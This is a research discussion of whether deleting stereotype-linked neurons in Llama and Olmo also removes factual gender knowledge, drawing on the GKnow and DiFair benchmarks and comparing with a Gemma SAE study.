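*DiFair*, by Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, introduced a benchmark to check whether debiasing also removes useful gender knowledge. Veloso and Schütze extended the idea with GKnow, a collection of 91,490 prompts that combine different gender cues with different kinds of answer. In "The sister is nice, isn't", the answer "she" is factual, while in "The nurse is nice, isn't" it rests only on a stereotype. The expected answer to other prompts is a gender word such as "female", a name, or a noun such as "mother". The experiments used 6,992 of these prompts, with 698 set aside for testing.

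Veloso and Schütze began with circuits, scoring the connections between the models' components. For a connection from component u to component v, the score is

(u* − u) × (average derivative of F with respect to v's input).

Here u is its output on the original prompt and u* is its output on a prompt with the other gender. This is attribution patching with the gradient averaged over five points on the path between the two prompts, as in integrated gradients. For each kind of prompt, they then looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance, and tested that circuit on the other kinds.

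In Llama, the circuit for stereotypical gender words recovered 100% of performance on factual prompts when the cue was a pronoun, 93% when it was a name and 83% when it was a noun like "sister". The factual circuits for pronouns, names and nouns recovered only 42%, 49% and 71% of performance on the stereotypical prompts, compared with 80% for the stereotypical circuit itself.

Veloso and Schütze treat this as evidence of entanglement in both directions, but the two directions differ. The stereotypical circuit completely solves the pronoun-based circuit's task, although the two share only 8% of the connections found in either. The stereotypical circuit is probably much larger and may contain most of the pronoun-based one. If so, stereotypes would depend on the components that handle factual gender and on additional ones, some of which might be safe to remove.

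### Deleting GKnow's neurons

Veloso and Schütze also scored the hidden neurons of the feed-forward layers, using integrated gradients of the probability of the expected word. Of Llama's 100 highest-scoring neurons for stereotypical gender words, 57 were also in the top 100 for factually gendered nouns, and 70 were in the top 100 for pronouns. In Olmo, the overlaps were 76 and 84.

The overlap between different kinds of answer was much smaller. Only nine of Llama's top 100 neurons for stereotypical pronouns were also in the top 100 for stereotypical gender words. The score therefore depends more on which word the model must produce than on whether that word is based on a fact or a stereotype. This matches the word-specific neurons that Liu and colleagues found in BERT.

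Veloso and Schütze's examples also suggest that the neurons act on the model's output. One neuron in Olmo's last layer lowers the probability of "she", "her" and "woman", while another, two layers earlier, raises "she" and "her" and lowers "he" and "his". Neurons like these would help the model choose gendered words after both "sister" and "nurse".

They then zeroed the top neurons for stereotypical gender words. The table shows the effect of zeroing 50 neurons on the average probabilities, in percent. "Neutral" means "they" or "person".

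| Model and prompts | Neurons zeroed | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stereotypical | 0 | 67.7 | 28.9 | 3.4 |
| Llama, stereotypical | 50 | 47.0 | 23.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama, factual | 0 | 91.5 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama, factual | 50 | 79.9 | 12.4 | 7.8 |
| Olmo, stereotypical | 0 | 63.7 | 26.6 | 9.7 |
| Olmo, stereotypical | 50 | 56.3 | 31.1 | 12.6 |
| Olmo, factual | 0 | 90.1 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
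| Olmo, factual | 50 | 82.8 | 13.5 | 3.7 |

At first glance, the edit to Llama seems fairly selective. It lowered the probability of the stereotypical answer by 21 percentage points and that of the factual answer by 12, and most of the lost probability went to neutral words. This shift is desirable, since "they" is a good pronoun for a nurse whose gender is unknown.

Judged by the ratio between the two genders' probabilities, however, the neurons chosen for stereotypes mattered more on factual prompts than on stereotypical ones. On factual prompts, Llama's average probability for the correct gender was 12.8 times that for the other gender before the edit and 6.5 times afterwards. On stereotypical prompts, the ratio fell only from 2.3 to 2.0. In Olmo, the factual ratio fell from 11.3 to 6.1 and the stereotypical one from 2.4 to 1.8.

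Results on DiFair are similar. The score used here is the difference between the probabilities of the most likely masculine and feminine words. Zeroing 50 neurons in Llama reduced this gap by about two thirds, both in sentences without gender cues (from 6.5 to 2.2 points) and in sentences with them (from 45.6 to 15.3). In Olmo, both gaps fell by roughly half. The edits seem to have weakened the models' preference for one gender in general, whether or not the sentence contained a gender cue.

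Testing on StereoSet alone would have missed this damage. The probability of Llama's stereotypical answers there fell from 65.3% to 62.6%, which is not a statistically significant change, and the benchmark has no factual gender prompts that could reveal the damage.

The controls are stronger than in the Gemma study. Zeroing 50 random neurons in Llama changed no average probability by more than 0.02 points. Veloso and Schütze also zeroed 50 neurons that appeared only in the stereotypical set, and the probability of the stereotypical answer rose slightly, from 67.7% to 68.0%. If separate stereotype neurons exist, this method didn't find any with much effect.

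Setting neurons to their average doesn't reliably avoid the damage. In Llama, it did less damage than zeroing them, and the probability of correct factual answers fell by only 3.3 points. In Olmo, that probability fell by 32.5 points, compared with 7.3 after zeroing.

The score may exaggerate the entanglement because it is high for neurons that help the model produce any word of the right type. Zeroing just the top five pronoun neurons in Olmo reduced the number of personal pronouns among the ten most likely continuations of each prompt from 308 to 130 in total, while verbs became more common. Scoring the gap between "she" and "he" would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't by itself distinguish words linked to a gender by stereotype, such as "nurse", from words that are gendered by definition, such as "sister".

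### Whether the studies disagree

The Gemma edits removed up to 100 SAE latents per layer at a single position, while the other study removed at most 50 neurons from the whole model. SAE latents might separate facts from stereotypes where neurons can't, but the two studies also differ in their models, prompts and measures, so comparing them can't show whether this is true.

They also define recognition differently. Matching a name to a gender is a statistical association, whereas the pronoun for "sister" follows from the word's meaning. Shan and Mueller count only whether the model picks the correct label, so they would miss a loss of confidence that left the label unchanged. In Veloso and Schütze's experiment, zeroing ten neurons in Olmo lowered the average probability of the correct factual answer by 4.6 points, but lowered the share of prompts on which it was the most likely answer by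 only 1.7 points.

GKnow covers only gender, so there is no conflict for race. For gender, the labelling experiment on Gemma changed so few answers that it provides little evidence about whether a stronger edit would have preserved recognition. The Winogender result is harder to dismiss, but it measures whether the model can resolve pronouns without relying on a stereotype and does not test words like "sister" and "father".

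A direct comparison would apply the Gemma edits to GKnow's factual and stereotypical prompts, with random latents as a control. Varying the strength of the edits would let researchers compare the loss of factual knowledge at the same reduction in stereotyping. The location of an edit may matter as much as which units it changes. Editing a neuron near the output that promotes "she" would affect both facts and stereotypes, while an earlier edit at the word "nurse" could weaken that word's association with women without affecting "sister".
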